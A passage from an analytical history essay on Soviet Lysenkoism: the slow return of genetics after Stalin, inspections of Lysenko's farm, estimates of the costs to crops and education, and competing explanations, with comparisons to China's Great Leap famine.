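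The two causes were also not independent, because belief in close planting made the false reports easier to accept, though it is hard to say how much easier. Officials were already announcing record wheat yields in June 1958, from fields sown the previous autumn, and An and colleagues attribute the leaders' optimism mainly to their faith in collective farms. Ambition and fear might have produced inflated figures without any theory about plants. But the theory gave Tan Zhenlin and Mao a reason to think that a harvest of 375 million tonnes was possible, and a planner who understood competition between plants would have had a strong reason to doubt it. A comparison of counties could not measure this part of the damage, because Beijing used the national harvest figure to decide how much grain to take and how much land to sow, and those decisions also affected villages that had never planted too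 densely.

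## The return of genetics after Stalin and what the ban had cost

When Nikolai Turbin attacked Lysenko in the *Botanical Journal* in late 1952, he disputed only Lysenko's views on the origin of species, and as late as 1954 he wrote that he stood by the rest of Michurinist biology. But a lecturer in his department at Leningrad University had been teaching ordinary chromosome genetics to a small circle of staff and advanced students since the early 1950s. The cell biologist Vladimir Aleksandrov reports this teaching in his memoir *Трудные годы советской биологии* ("Difficult Years of Soviet Biology", 1993), which draws on notes he made at the time. He was one of Lysenko's most active opponents, so his judgements of people need more caution than his dates.

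The articles broke the censorship, but normal teaching and research in genetics did not resume for about another twelve years. Lysenko's supporters still held the jobs, and from 1954 Nikita Khrushchev, the new Party leader, protected them.

Refuting the doctrine also used up a lot of research time. Olga Lepeshinskaya, an old revolutionary allied with Lysenko, taught that cells could form out of shapeless "living matter". She cited sturgeon eggs, whose nuclei supposedly dissolved and re-formed. In 1953 T. I. Faleeva showed that Lepeshinskaya had missed the nuclei because she had not looked at enough slices of the eggs. A researcher has to cut an egg into more than 200 slices to examine it under a microscope, and the nucleus appears in only one or two of them. Competent biologists already knew that Lepeshinskaya was wrong, but Aleksandrov thought the work worth doing because officials and students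 didn't know it.

### The letter of 1955

In 1955 Aleksandrov, the botanist Daniil Lebedev and the geneticist Yuri Olenov wrote a 21-page letter to the Party's ruling committee. Soviet citizens often sent the authorities collective letters of praise, but a collective letter of criticism looked like organized opposition. The three therefore first collected signatures that would reassure others, including those of the Botanical Institute's director, who was a Party member, and the secretary of the Party organization at the Zoological Institute.

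Aleksandrov's story about a similar appeal in the early 1960s shows why this mattered. An academician flatly refused to sign it. A few days later, someone mistakenly brought him the same paper, which now had two eminent names on it, and he signed without a word.

The 1955 letter had 297 signatories, some of whom had recently promoted Michurinist biology. Another 24 scientists, including the physicists Andrei Sakharov, Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, signed a short statement of support, and 13 mathematicians sent their own letter. This may be why some historians speak of more than 300 signatories.

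The letter's signatories argued partly on economic grounds. They cited American figures showing that hybrid maize had within a few years produced enough extra grain to pay for developing the atomic bomb. Soviet breeders had started similar work in the early 1930s, at Vavilov's urging, but Lysenko's followers had shut it down. The signatories wanted the Party to declare that Lysenko's 1948 report was his personal opinion, and to restore genetics in breeding, research and teaching. They also wanted new leaders for VASKhNIL, the Institute of Genetics and the biology division of the Academy of Sciences.

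According to Aleksandrov, the Party responded to only two of the letter's six demands. Lysenko stepped down as president of VASKhNIL in 1956, but his successor, Pavel Lobanov, had chaired the August 1948 session. The more useful change came at the Academy of Sciences, where the biochemist Vladimir Engelhardt replaced Aleksandr Oparin, a supporter of Lysenko, as head of biology.

### Khrushchev at Gorki Leninskie

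The response was so weak largely because Khrushchev had visited Lysenko's experimental farm. In the summer of 1954 Lysenko showed him round Gorki Leninskie, outside Moscow, where Lysenko was testing mixtures of manure, soil and mineral fertilizer. Khrushchev was still talking about the "striking results" in 1957. That spring he told farm workers that few scientists understood the land as well as Lysenko, and that the country needed cows like the ones Lysenko described, which gave milk with 6% fat after crossing with a Jersey bull.

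Khrushchev had seen good crops, but a visitor cannot tell from looking at a field how much other fertilizer it has received or how the crops would have grown without the mixture.

Fertilizer experts took a risk by disagreeing with Lysenko. In January 1957 a group of soil scientists and agrochemists at VASKhNIL resolved that his method had no scientific basis and was hindering the sensible use of manure and mineral fertilizer. In April Khrushchev read their resolution to a conference in Gorky, condemned it, and named all 12 people who had adopted it.

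Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, went to Khrushchev's country house to plead for the geneticists, and they quarrelled. Khrushchev's son-in-law recalled him complaining afterwards that the country needed bread and these people were breeding flies. In July 1962 Khrushchev went back to Gorki Leninskie with other Party leaders and was just as impressed. He even praised planting trees in nests, which foresters had rejected years earlier.

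### Shelter among the physicists

Officials had removed geneticists by simple order after 1948, but Lysenko's appointees were much harder to remove. They could insist on the formal rules of employment, and officials treated attempts to replace them as revenge.

Aleksandrov met the same resistance when the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* commissioned an article on cells from him. The editors accepted it in January 1956, after he had appealed to the Central Committee. The biology editor, himself a former geneticist, then rewrote the part on chromosomes to present established findings as suggestions. Aleksandrov got his text restored, but the editor added a footnote saying that not all biologists believed in genes, and Aleksandrov could only get it marked as the editor's.

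Geneticists could rarely get their old posts back, but physicists could help them find new ones. The state depended on physicists for its nuclear weapons and had largely left their science alone. The state also needed to know what radiation does to living things, and studying that properly required studying mutations. On 22 June 1956, after three years of lobbying, the Academy of Sciences set up a laboratory of radiation genetics in its Institute of Biological Physics. Nikolai Dubinin, a prominent geneticist, ran it and hired many colleagues who had been unemployed or working in other fields since 1948. Kurchatov's atomic energy institute opened a biology department in 1958. Sos Alikhanian, who had recanted at the August session, worked there on the genetics of microbes.

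In 1957 the academy founded the Institute of Cytology and Genetics near Novosibirsk in Siberia, nearly 3,000 kilometres from Moscow. Dubinin was its first director, but he soon lost the post because Khrushchev objected to him. His successor, Dmitri Belyaev, kept the institute going and became known for breeding tame foxes.

These laboratories kept genetics research alive, but they did not train agronomists or decide what farms sowed. Leningrad University restored genetics teaching unusually early. Biologists dismissed in 1948 began returning there after 1953, and genetics lectures resumed in 1955, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. In 1963 Mikhail Lobashev, whose job Turbin had taken in 1948, published the first proper genetics textbook since the ban.

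### The vote on Nuzhdin

Lysenko became president of VASKhNIL again in 1961, but only for about a year. In June 1964 his long-standing ally Nikolai Nuzhdin came up for election as a full member of the Academy of Sciences. Engelhardt, Tamm and Sakharov spoke against him. Sakharov said that Nuzhdin shared responsibility with Lysenko for the backwardness of Soviet biology and the persecution of real scientists. The members voted by secret ballot and rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious and reportedly talked of closing the academy.

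That October Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. According to Young, one of the main charges against him was that farming had stagnated since 1958. His critics pointed especially to his Virgin Lands programme of 1954, which had ploughed up huge areas of dry steppe. Lysenko had written a scientific memorandum supporting the programme and remained its chief scientific adviser.

### Opening the farm's books

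In early 1965 the Academy of Sciences sent a commission to inspect the farm at Gorki Leninskie, which it could hardly have done while Khrushchev was in charge. Lysenko had used the farm to persuade two visiting delegations of Party leaders, and its staff had kept records of the herd and the fields. The academy's journal published the commission's findings later that year.

Lysenko had crossed large dairy cows with Jersey bulls, a small breed known for rich milk. He claimed that if the cows ate well during pregnancy, their calves would combine the mother's size and milk yield with the Jersey's butterfat, and would pass on these traits without loss. Inspectors found that the milk had become richer, but each cow gave much less of it. The farm had also fed the animals lavishly and got rid of cows whose milk was low in fat, which raises a herd's average fat content whether or not Lysenko's theory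 is correct.

Fat content alone is a poor way to judge a herd. A cow that gives 6,000 kilograms of milk a year at 3.7% fat produces 222 kilograms of butterfat. If her crossbred daughter gives 4,400 kilograms at 5%, she produces 220. The fat percentage is about a third higher, but the farm gets no more butterfat and 1,600 kilograms less milk.

Lysenko's claim about inheritance also affected other farms, which bought his crossbred bulls. Suppose ordinary cows average 3.7% fat and Jerseys 5.7%, and daughters inherit the average of their parents' levels. The first cross averages 4.7%. When a crossbred bull mates with ordinary cows, their daughters average 4.2%, and another cross with ordinary cattle lowers the average to 3.95%. Lysenko's theory predicted that the gain would last, so a farm that believed him could replace a good herd with one that gave less milk with only slightly more fat in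 it.

The evidence for the fertilizer mixtures was no better. Lysenko thought that fertilizer fed soil microbes, which then fed the plants, and that mixing it with manure and earth would make a small amount go further. The inspectors concluded that the farm's good harvests did not support his theory, because the fields had also received plenty of ordinary manure and fertilizer and the trials lacked fair comparisons.

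Aleksandrov calls the farm's achievements a show put on for visitors. That seems a fair description of their effect, though Lysenko rejected the inspection's findings and probably believed the achievements were real. The inspection took weeks and needed little more than the farm's own records, so officials could have done much the same in 1955, before Khrushchev recommended the method to the whole country.

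### Lysenkoists who kept their posts

Lysenko lost the Institute of Genetics in 1965 but kept the farm. Lobanov became president of VASKhNIL again that year and stayed until 1978. Lysenko's followers continued to run departments and faculties in the agricultural colleges, where they trained new supporters. In a 1974 report, Lysenko still denied that DNA contains any code. He also complained that the authorities were using administrative pressure to suppress his ideas.

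Genetics was now legal, but investigating its history was still dangerous. Borinskaya and colleagues write that a tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and that the authorities prosecuted people who investigated the August session or forced them out of the country. Zhores Medvedev published his history of the affair in New York in 1969, and the government took away his citizenship in 1973. *Pravda* printed most of the 1955 letter in January 1989, more than 33 years after the signatories sent it.

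This silence made the damage harder to measure. Aleksandrov lists many of Lysenko's methods that farms had to adopt on a large scale without proper trials, but gives no total for the losses. In one of them, farms had to cross-pollinate wheat and other crops that normally fertilize themselves, to stop varieties from "degenerating". This mixed up the pure lines that breeders had spent years establishing, a kind of harm that yield statistics would be slow to show. Aleksandrov says the country lost many of its best varieties as a result.

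### What the wheat yields can show

The biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins argued in 1976 that Lysenkoism did not seem to have harmed wheat, the most important crop. According to Young's summary of their essay, they based this on yield statistics. Their argument is a reason not to blame Lysenko for every bad Soviet harvest. Farms were also short of fertilizer, machinery and motivated workers, and these shortages probably held yields down more than poor breeding did.

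A serious loss could easily go unnoticed in yield statistics. Suppose that wheat yielded 800 kilograms per hectare in 1948, and that normal breeding would have raised this by 1% a year. By 1964 the yield would have been 938 kilograms. If the ban had halved the rate of improvement, it would have been 866. On 60 million hectares, the difference is about 4.3 million tonnes a year, or less than 8% of the crop. By comparison, the total Soviet grain harvest fell by nearly a quarter between 1962 and 1963, mostly because of drought. Yields would also have risen in both cases, so a graph of them would show growth despite the loss.

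The Soviet figures also include the work of breeders who ignored Lysenko in practice. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had called his methods Michurinist in 1948, bred high-yielding, short-stemmed wheats while Lysenko was in power. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take this as evidence that the campaign against genetics was less thorough than historians had thought. Luk'ianenko's best-known variety, Bezostaya 1, came out in 1959 and covered more than 10 million hectares by about 1970. Its short straw came from an Argentine wheat with Japanese ancestry, the kind of distant parent that Vavilov had sent expeditions to find.

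Luk'ianenko's success supports Lewontin and Levins on the size of the damage to wheat, but is poor evidence that the ban was harmless. It shows what one capable breeder could do if he was careful about what he called his work. Nobody knows how many other capable breeders were in prison, had changed profession or were trying to "train" plants by Lysenko's methods during the ban.

Weak breeding also tends to do more harm as farming improves. Ordinary tall wheat falls over when given a lot of nitrogen, while short wheat can stay upright and turn the nitrogen into grain. A better variety might have made little difference on the poorly fertilized fields of 1950. By the late 1960s Soviet farms were getting much more fertilizer, so the lack of better varieties would have mattered more.

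Maize is the clearest case of a lost opportunity. If Soviet farms had matched the American gain from hybrid seed, roughly 400 kilograms per hectare, on 5 million hectares, they would have harvested an extra 2 million tonnes a year. The gain might have been smaller on colder, drier land. But Khrushchev wanted maize badly enough to buy hybrid seed from Iowa in the 1950s, while still protecting Lysenko, whose followers had ended Soviet work on hybrid maize.

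### Doctors without genetics

The damage to education probably lasted longer than any damage to crops. Young reports that no genetics textbooks came out between 1938 and the early 1960s. Turbin's 1950 textbook had "Genetics" in its title but denied that genes existed. Generations of medical students learned no genetics, and research on human heredity stopped. A doctor who graduated at 24 in 1955 could have practised until about 1990, and would have had to learn about inherited disease on their own.

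Biology also changed fastest in these years. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. Their article appeared in Russian, but in an obscure volume on the chemistry of nucleotides that sold out immediately. In April 1956 Lysenko told an audience in Odessa that heredity was a matter for biologists and that chemists should keep out of it. Borinskaya and colleagues consider the backwardness of Soviet biology the main consequence of the 1948 session. They think Russian biology still suffers from it because several generations of biologists trained under Lysenko's doctrine.

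### East Germany's geneticists

Michurinist biology never took hold in East Germany, even though its communist government depended on Moscow. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Georg Schneider, who ran the Ernst Haeckel House, was almost the only researcher in the country who tried to demonstrate the inheritance of acquired traits. He used axolotls, a kind of salamander.

The geneticist Hans Stubbe directed the crop plant institute at Gatersleben and, from 1951, was president of East Germany's academy of agricultural sciences. His staff repeated Lysenko's grafting experiments on tomatoes and found that grafting did not transfer hereditary traits between plants. Stubbe published the results and kept both posts. Lysenko headed the equivalent Soviet academy, and a Soviet breeder who got the same result would have had to report it there.

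East Germany's open border probably helped protect its geneticists. Until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, unhappy scientists could leave by taking a train across the city, so the government had good reason not to drive its biologists out. East German students could learn genetics from people who had never had to stop practising it. Comparing East German and Soviet harvests would reveal little about the benefit, because the two countries' soils, fertilizer supplies and farms were so different.

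### Lysenko's defenders and epigenetics

Several Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation since 2000. In a book published with support from the Ministry of Culture in 2014, his former student Pyotr Kononkov credited him with saving the country from famine and called geneticists national traitors. Zhivotovsky, whose book came out the same year, makes the more moderate claim that Lysenko was one of the founders of plant developmental biology in Russia. This claim has some merit if it refers to his early work on temperature and flowering, but it does not justify the vernalization campaign or the ban on genetics.

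*In the Footsteps of Trofim Denisovich Lysenko*, a Russian article from about 2025, argues that Lysenko was right to use Jersey bulls to raise the butterfat content of milk, and proposes a state herd of 10,000 crossbred cows. Crossing with Jerseys does raise butterfat, as any geneticist would have predicted in 1954, but Lysenko wrongly expected the gain to survive repeated crossing with ordinary cattle.

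Some defenders of Lysenko, including Zhivotovsky, present him as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of lasting changes in how genes work that do not alter the DNA sequence and are sometimes inherited. MIT Technology Review's *When Biology Meets Ideology* (2016), a review of the historian Loren Graham's book *Lysenko's Ghost*, explains that epigenetics adds to the genetics Lysenko rejected and does not overturn it. The review also says that some Russian scientists avoid legitimate work on epigenetics because they find the association with Lysenko embarrassing.

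Vernalization is now a standard example of an epigenetic effect. In the plants that biologists have studied most closely, cold changes how cells package a gene that controls flowering, and the cells keep this change as they divide. But the plant resets the gene when it forms seed, so the effect lasts only one generation.

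## Ideology or the demand for quick harvests: what drove Lysenkoism

Soviet leaders badly wanted more grain, yet they supported Lysenko for some thirty years although his methods did not produce it. Roll-Hansen (2013), a Norwegian historian of science, calls it a riddle that a government so proud of being scientific rejected the science it needed, and he doubts that Stalin's wilfulness is enough to explain it. Other explanations include Marxist doctrine, the farm crisis, a Soviet theory of how to judge truth, scientists' competition for political backing, and distrust of educated experts. Most historians combine several of these but disagree about which mattered most.

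### What Stalin crossed out

Marxists held that better conditions would produce better people, so a biology in which conditions change heredity might seem to suit Marxism. Medvedev thinks this biology appealed to Bolsheviks in general and that Stalin was a convinced Lamarckian. In a 1906 essay, Stalin wrote that neo-Lamarckism was displacing neo-Darwinism. In October 1947 he wrote to Lysenko that people who denied the inheritance of acquired traits were not worth discussing. He kept large greenhouses at his country houses and urged guests to try slices of lemon grown in Moscow. He also insisted on planting lemon trees in Crimea, where frost killed them.

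The best evidence of what Stalin believed is his edits to Lysenko's 1948 speech. Lysenko kept the marked-up draft in his office to show visitors, and sent the original to the Party archive after Stalin died. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found it there in the early 1990s. Stalin had gone through all 49 pages. He removed "Soviet" from the title and cut a section on the false foundations of bourgeois biology. Beside the claim that all science depends on class, he wrote "Ha, ha, ha" and asked about mathematics and Darwin. He changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics" and added a sentence that said the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than Weismann's followers in the disputes of the early 20th century.

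These edits suggest that if ideology led Stalin to support Lysenko, it was more the belief that organisms inherit acquired traits than the belief that science depends on class. He strengthened the claim about inheritance but deleted the argument that genetics was false because it belonged to the wrong class. "Reactionary" is still a political insult, but Stalin would hardly have deleted the class argument if it had been his main reason for supporting Lysenko. Medvedev thinks the atomic bomb had changed Stalin's mind about class and science, since physicists in capitalist countries had built it. Roll-Hansen (2010), in *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, suggests that the leaders sincerely thought Lysenko was right and expected scientists abroad to eventually agree.

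It is much less clear that Marxism required belief in acquired inheritance. In *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), the American historian David Joravsky found that Lysenkoism did not grow out of Lamarck's ideas. Young accepts this and adds that Lysenko's side had begun to abandon natural selection before Stalin's 1906 essay was republished in 1946. Soviet geneticists also had a respectable Marxist argument that genetics is the materialist theory because genes are material things.

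The political labels also changed with Soviet foreign policy. Lysenko and his supporters called genetics a fascist science until the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, then dropped the word. Geneticists, as deJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe, then had to say less about their foreign colleagues' opposition to fascism.

Lamarckism was also strong in France and Germany, yet Borinskaya and colleagues report that biologists there condemned the August 1948 session. Many people held the belief without banning anything, but in the Soviet Union a man who held it had the power to dismiss every geneticist in the country.

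### Whoever promised soonest

Joravsky put more weight on the farm crisis. He argued that leaders who had wrecked farming through collectivization turned to whoever offered the quickest remedy. A decree of August 1931 supports him. According to Medvedev, it ordered farms across the country to replace low-yielding crops with better varieties within two years, and cut the time allowed for developing a new variety from 10–12 years to four or five. The new wheat was supposed to yield well, be rich in protein, and withstand cold, drought and disease.

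Vavilov and most geneticists thought these goals were unreasonable. Yet geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years, the period set in the decree, so they may simply have accepted the deadline. Lysenko promised new varieties in two to three years.

Choosing the fastest promise works badly even when everyone is honest. Suppose a new wheat takes 10 years to breed, and ten breeders make independent estimates that are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The lowest estimate will typically be about 7 years, so a minister who always hires the most optimistic breeder will usually be disappointed. If an eleventh breeder says 3 years without caring whether it is true, he will get the job, and the others will have to match his promise or lose their funding.

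Stalin's impatience was partly ideological. In the late 1920s Soviet economists argued over whether a plan had to respect existing constraints or could overcome them by effort. People called the cautious side "geneticists", though the dispute had nothing to do with heredity. According to Young, Stalin sided with their opponents in 1928. In that atmosphere, a breeder who asked for ten years could sound disloyal as well as slow.

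The crisis explains very well why leaders first listened to Lysenko, but the main difficulty for Joravsky's explanation is that they kept listening after the deadlines passed. A government that wanted only grain had good reason to drop Lysenko by the late 1930s, when it had the poor vernalization results. It could also have taken up hybrid maize, which American farmers were already growing on a huge scale.

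The demand for quick harvests better explains Khrushchev's support for Lysenko. By the time Khrushchev took power, Lysenko's position had weakened. Isaak Prezent, his chief theorist, had lost his posts and his Party membership in 1951. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, describes harsh criticism of Lysenko within the Central Committee during Stalin's last years, part of a wider move toward valuing scientific truth over Party loyalty. Khrushchev backed him anyway because he promised richer milk and cheaper fertilizer. Medvedev attributes this more to impulsiveness than to conviction about heredity. Pollock thinks Khrushchev also wanted to reassert the importance of Party loyalty, so ideology still played some part. But the government now allowed physicists to shelter geneticists while Lysenko advised farms, which suggests that a leader could want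 the harvests Lysenko promised without wishing to abolish genetics.

### Judging a theory by the harvest

Roll-Hansen's own explanation is the "practice criterion", which he discussed in *The Practice Criterion and the Rise of Lysenkoism* (1989). Under this rule, the basic test of a theory's truth was whether it brought economic and social success, usually in the short run and as judged by politicians.

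Judging theories partly by their results is reasonable, and a theory of heredity that never helps anyone breed a better plant deserves some suspicion. But without a fair comparison, a good harvest is weak evidence for a theory. The practice criterion also gives whoever announces the harvest a say in what is true. If a ministry orders farms to vernalize their seed and then declares the campaign a success, it has supposedly confirmed a theory of plant development without a trial.

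The rule affected scientists as well as politicians. Roll-Hansen argues that Soviet research grew too fast in the 1920s and 1930s to maintain normal standards for staff, and that Marxist theory encouraged people to blur the distinction between facts and values. Both left leaders with worse advice. *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021) gives an example from 1937, when Lysenko announced that he had turned a winter wheat called Kooperatorka into a spring wheat. He had tested two samples, one of which died. The survivor could have come from a stray seed or an accidental cross, but Lysenko moved on to another subject.

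Zinovy Beletsky, a philosopher at Moscow University, applied the same standard to Lysenko's critics. In a 1948 attack on the university's biologists, he pointed out that their February conference had lasted a week and included about 40 reports, and asked whether any of them had dealt with biology's achievements on farms. A geneticist could have answered by citing the varieties breeders had already produced.

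That answer is also the main difficulty for Roll-Hansen. If officials had applied the practice criterion honestly, it would have ruined Lysenko. Petr Konstantinov had found almost no gain from vernalization, and branching wheat had yielded half the regional average at Odessa. The criterion did damage because the people reporting results were afraid or had already committed themselves to success.

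### Why physicists escaped

Some Soviet philosophers thought quantum mechanics and relativity were as "idealist" as genetics, so physics would have been in serious danger if doctrine alone had decided which sciences to ban. Organizers scheduled a national conference for March 1949 at which physicists would face the same kind of public criticism as geneticists had, but the Party secretariat postponed it indefinitely.

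Borinskaya and colleagues give the usual explanation that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference, because the government needed an atomic bomb. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, doubts this. His archival evidence suggests that Dmitrii Shepilov, the propaganda official who had approved Yuri Zhdanov's lecture, quietly maneuvered to get the secretariat to agree that the conference was badly prepared, possibly with help from Sergei Vavilov. The underlying quarrel was largely between physicists at Moscow University and more privileged ones at the Academy of Sciences.

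The two accounts may both be partly right, since it is easier to persuade officials to delay a meeting when they need the people it would attack. But the bomb seems not to have been the only thing that could protect a science. In chemistry, Gennadi Chelintsev tried to take over the field by attacking Linus Pauling's theory of chemical bonds as a bourgeois deviation. According to Flores, when he put a resolution to a congress in 1951, only he voted for it. Roll-Hansen adds that physics had a well-established body of theory, while genetics and plant physiology were younger and more controversial.

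The practice criterion can work when failure is hard to hide, so the same demand for useful results helped physicists and hurt biologists. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, no frightened official could have made a failed explosion look like a success. The effect of a wheat treatment was spread over thousands of farms and mixed up with the weather, and reports of it reached Moscow through people who had reason to exaggerate.

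### Scientists looking for patrons

Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) emphasizes how scientists and Party officials used each other. Geneticists lobbied too, and a letter from a group of them to Andrei Zhdanov led to the October 1939 conference. After the war the wheat geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who worked for a time in the Central Committee's propaganda department, campaigned for a new genetics institute with himself as director. He also asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. They responded with translations and critical reviews, which impressed Soviet officials until the Cold War made foreign support a liability.

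Kojevnikov goes further and argues that politicians rarely had plans of their own for the sciences. They encouraged public criticism, which was a normal ritual within the Party, and rival scientists put their quarrels into political language and asked the leaders to settle them. Propaganda officials received so many denunciations that they could take only a few seriously. Lysenko was skilled at making such appeals. In April 1948, when he was the most powerful biologist in the country, he complained to Stalin as though he led a persecuted minority. Kojevnikov criticizes Krementsov for treating the whole campaign as an attempt by the Party to control science, a view he thinks generalizes too much from biology.

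Kojevnikov's best case is linguistics, where Stalin restored an internationally accepted science less than two years after banning another in 1948. Nikolai Marr had taught that language is a class phenomenon, and his followers dominated the field. In October 1948 they borrowed the titles of their main speeches from Lysenko's. In April 1950 the leaders of Soviet Georgia introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, one of the few linguists who still opposed Marr openly. Stalin asked him to write an article for *Pravda*, and in June published one of his own denying that language depends on class. Marr's followers lost their posts, and Soviet linguists returned to the traditional methods that foreign linguists also used.

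Competition for patrons explains this pattern better than a fixed doctrine. This explanation is weaker for biology, where Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side by October 1947. Lobbying probably affected when and how Stalin acted, but not which theory he favoured.

### The peasant's son and the professors

In *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (1976), Lewontin and Levins treat the affair as part of a social conflict. Both were biologists and Marxists, and neither defended Lysenko's science. In a passage quoted by Young, they write that most senior scientists of 1930 came from the old middle classes. Many had strongly opposed the Bolsheviks, but the state kept most of them in their posts because it seemed to have no choice. Vavilov, however, was enthusiastic about the revolution from early on. Lysenko came from a peasant family and got most of his training after the revolution. Late in life he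 told the historian Loren Graham that geneticists like Vavilov had not wanted to make room for a simple peasant.

The other half of their argument is about peasants who resisted collectivization by slaughtering their animals and destroying crops. Leaders who would not admit why the peasants resisted had to look for a technical cure, and vernalization also gave collective farmers a role as experimenters. In 1929 the newspaper *Bednota* was already campaigning for village laboratories where farmers could try their own methods.

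Resentment of professors probably helped Lysenko a great deal, but it does not explain which scientists the state persecuted. The brothers Nikolai and Sergei Vavilov came from a wealthy family. Nikolai died in prison, and two and a half years later Sergei became president of the Academy of Sciences. Lysenko was also an imperfect hero of the rural poor, since deJong-Lambert and Krementsov describe his family as well-to-do, and the state was deporting well-to-do peasants in the early 1930s.

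Before the revolution, Nikolai Demchinsky and his son Boris wanted Russia to grow its cereals in beds, much as gardeners grow vegetables. Like the Soviet Union, tsarist Russia had hungry years and a government that wanted better harvests, but it never officially adopted their method. A food shortage and an attractive promise were therefore not enough to win official adoption. Olga Elina emphasizes the help that scientists gave Lysenko.

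The two cases also differed in the state's power over farms. Before 1917 no ministry could order millions of peasant households to sow a certain way, and each household could watch a neighbour try the beds first. By 1932 most of these households belonged to collective farms, which had to follow sowing orders. With only one case on each side, nobody can tell whether the scientists' support or the state's power made more difference.

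### What the explanations predict about China

China provides another test, because its Party copied some of these conditions and lacked others.

| Explanation | What it predicts for China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marxist doctrine on heredity | Bad farming methods fade after the Party lifts the ban on genetics in 1956 | The most extreme methods came in 1958 |
| Leaders in a farm crisis | Extreme methods follow a collapse in harvests | They followed a jump in targets, before the collapse |
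| Practice criterion | Officials treat reported harvests as proof | They did, with the "satellite" fields |
| Competition for patrons | A scientist wins over the leaders and defeats his rivals | Mostly local officials competed, by promising higher yields |
| Distrust of experts | The Party trusts peasants over agronomists | It praised peasant knowledge but overrode farmers' doubts about dense planting |

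Of these explanations, the practice criterion fits the Chinese case best. Doctrine explains little if it means a theory of heredity, but it explains more if it includes Lysenko's claim that plants of the same species do not compete. That claim outlasted the ban on genetics, and Mao repeated something very like it. Joravsky's explanation needs adjusting because China's leaders in early 1958 were ambitious but not yet desperate. Distrust of experts explains the treatment of agronomists much better than that of older farmers, who knew from experience how densely to plant.

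### Where ideology is needed

Pressure for results is enough to explain why the government ordered farms to vernalize seed in 1931. The technique did not depend on acquired inheritance, so a leader with no opinion about genes could have made the same mistake. Pressure probably also explains most of Khrushchev's support for Lysenko, although the show farm at Gorki Leninskie helped persuade him.

The 1948 ban on genetics is different, because neither stopping medical students from learning Mendel's ratios nor destroying laboratory strains of fruit flies could increase any harvest. Stalin's beliefs about heredity seem necessary to explain the ban, along with the Cold War suspicion of foreign science. But the beliefs were one ruler's, and a different Marxist in his place might well have sided with the geneticists.

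Both ideology and the demand for quick harvests are needed to explain Stalin's support for branching wheat. He wanted a huge increase in yields after a famine, which gave him a reason to gamble on an unusual plant. When Lysenko reported the failures of 1947, Stalin's belief that plants could adapt gave him a reason to keep trying. Someone who thought the wheat's faults were fixed in its genes would have expected it to fail again, and might have used the next year's land and labour for something else.

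## A target pursued hard and a target pursued with false beliefs

A planner choosing among several actions predicts the result of each, scores the predicted results and takes the action with the best score. This can cause harm when the score leaves out something people need, as when a farm director knowingly ships away the grain his village would eat in spring. It can also cause harm when the prediction is wrong, as when a director sows every field with "toughened" wheat that will not grow as he expects.

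| | Beliefs roughly true | Beliefs false |
|---|---|---|
| Target close to what people need | Flood relief in Hebei, 1956 | Resettlement in Tanzania, 1973–76 |
| Target far from what people need | Soviet collectivization, as a way to take grain | Chinese grain procurement, 1959 |

After floods in 1956, the Chinese government cut grain procurement in Hebei province to 1.25 million tonnes, from 1.65 million the year before, and sent grain in, according to Fan and colleagues. It knew roughly what had happened and took some account of what villagers would eat.

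*Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, describes the Tanzanian case. President Julius Nyerere wanted farmers to have schools, hospitals and clean water, so his government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages. Many ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard the crops, and crowding spread cholera and cattle disease.

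Collectivization fits its category less neatly. Scott, whom DeLong quotes, judged that collective farms may have failed badly at production but worked well enough for taking grain and controlling the countryside. Soviet planners had also hoped for bigger harvests, so some of their beliefs were false, but the beliefs they needed for taking grain were sound. In 1959 Chinese officials wanted to take all the grain above subsistence needs, and they also greatly overestimated how much that was.

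### Two tests for a disaster

Two questions help sort out the causes of a disaster. Would it have happened if the planner had pursued the same target with true beliefs? Would it have happened if the planner had held the same false beliefs but pursued a milder target? If the answer to both is no, the harsh target and the false beliefs were both necessary for the disaster.

The order to vernalize seed clearly depended on a false belief. A ministry that wanted grain just as badly, but knew that the average gain would not replace the extra seed, would have had no reason to give it. With a milder target, the ministry would probably still have liked the idea, but it could have waited for the trials that four specialists requested in 1929 and lost only a few experimental plots.

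True beliefs would have prevented only part of the loss in the shelterbelts. Foresters who knew that oaks compete would have spaced or thinned them, though drought and the Ural climate would still have killed many trees. A milder target would have meant fewer belts and so fewer dead oaks, but oaks planted in nests would have been no more likely to survive. The false belief caused most of the loss, and the size of the plan determined how widely it was applied.

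Close planting depends much more on the target. A planner who wants a fraction x more grain, and thinks that plants do not compete, sows x more seed. On the illustrative yield curve 4d/(1 + d)², where d is the density, this loses a share of the harvest equal to

(x / (2 + x))²

A planner who falsely believes in close planting and wants 10% more grain loses about 0.2% of the crop, too little to notice. If he wants 38% more, as Huaiyang county did for 1958, he loses about 2.5%, and if he wants four times the harvest, the loss is 36%. A planner with true beliefs loses nothing this way, however high the target, because he leaves the planting density alone and looks for grain elsewhere. So close planting was nearly harmless if either the target was modest or the planner's beliefs were true.

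More evidence supports a similar conclusion about the grain quotas. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, an earlier version of the study by Meng, Qian and Yared, puts food production in 1959 at almost three times what the population needed for subsistence. That ratio depends on how subsistence is defined, but it suggests that officials who knew the real harvests could have fed the villages and still shipped grain to the cities.

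The leaders would also have had to want the villagers to survive. Fan and colleagues think Mao did, because peasants were his base and he knew that famines had helped bring down dynasties. They contrast this with the historian Robert Conquest's view that Stalin used the Soviet famine of the early 1930s to punish Ukrainian nationalism and resistance to collectivization. If Conquest is right, accurate harvest figures would not have saved those peasants.

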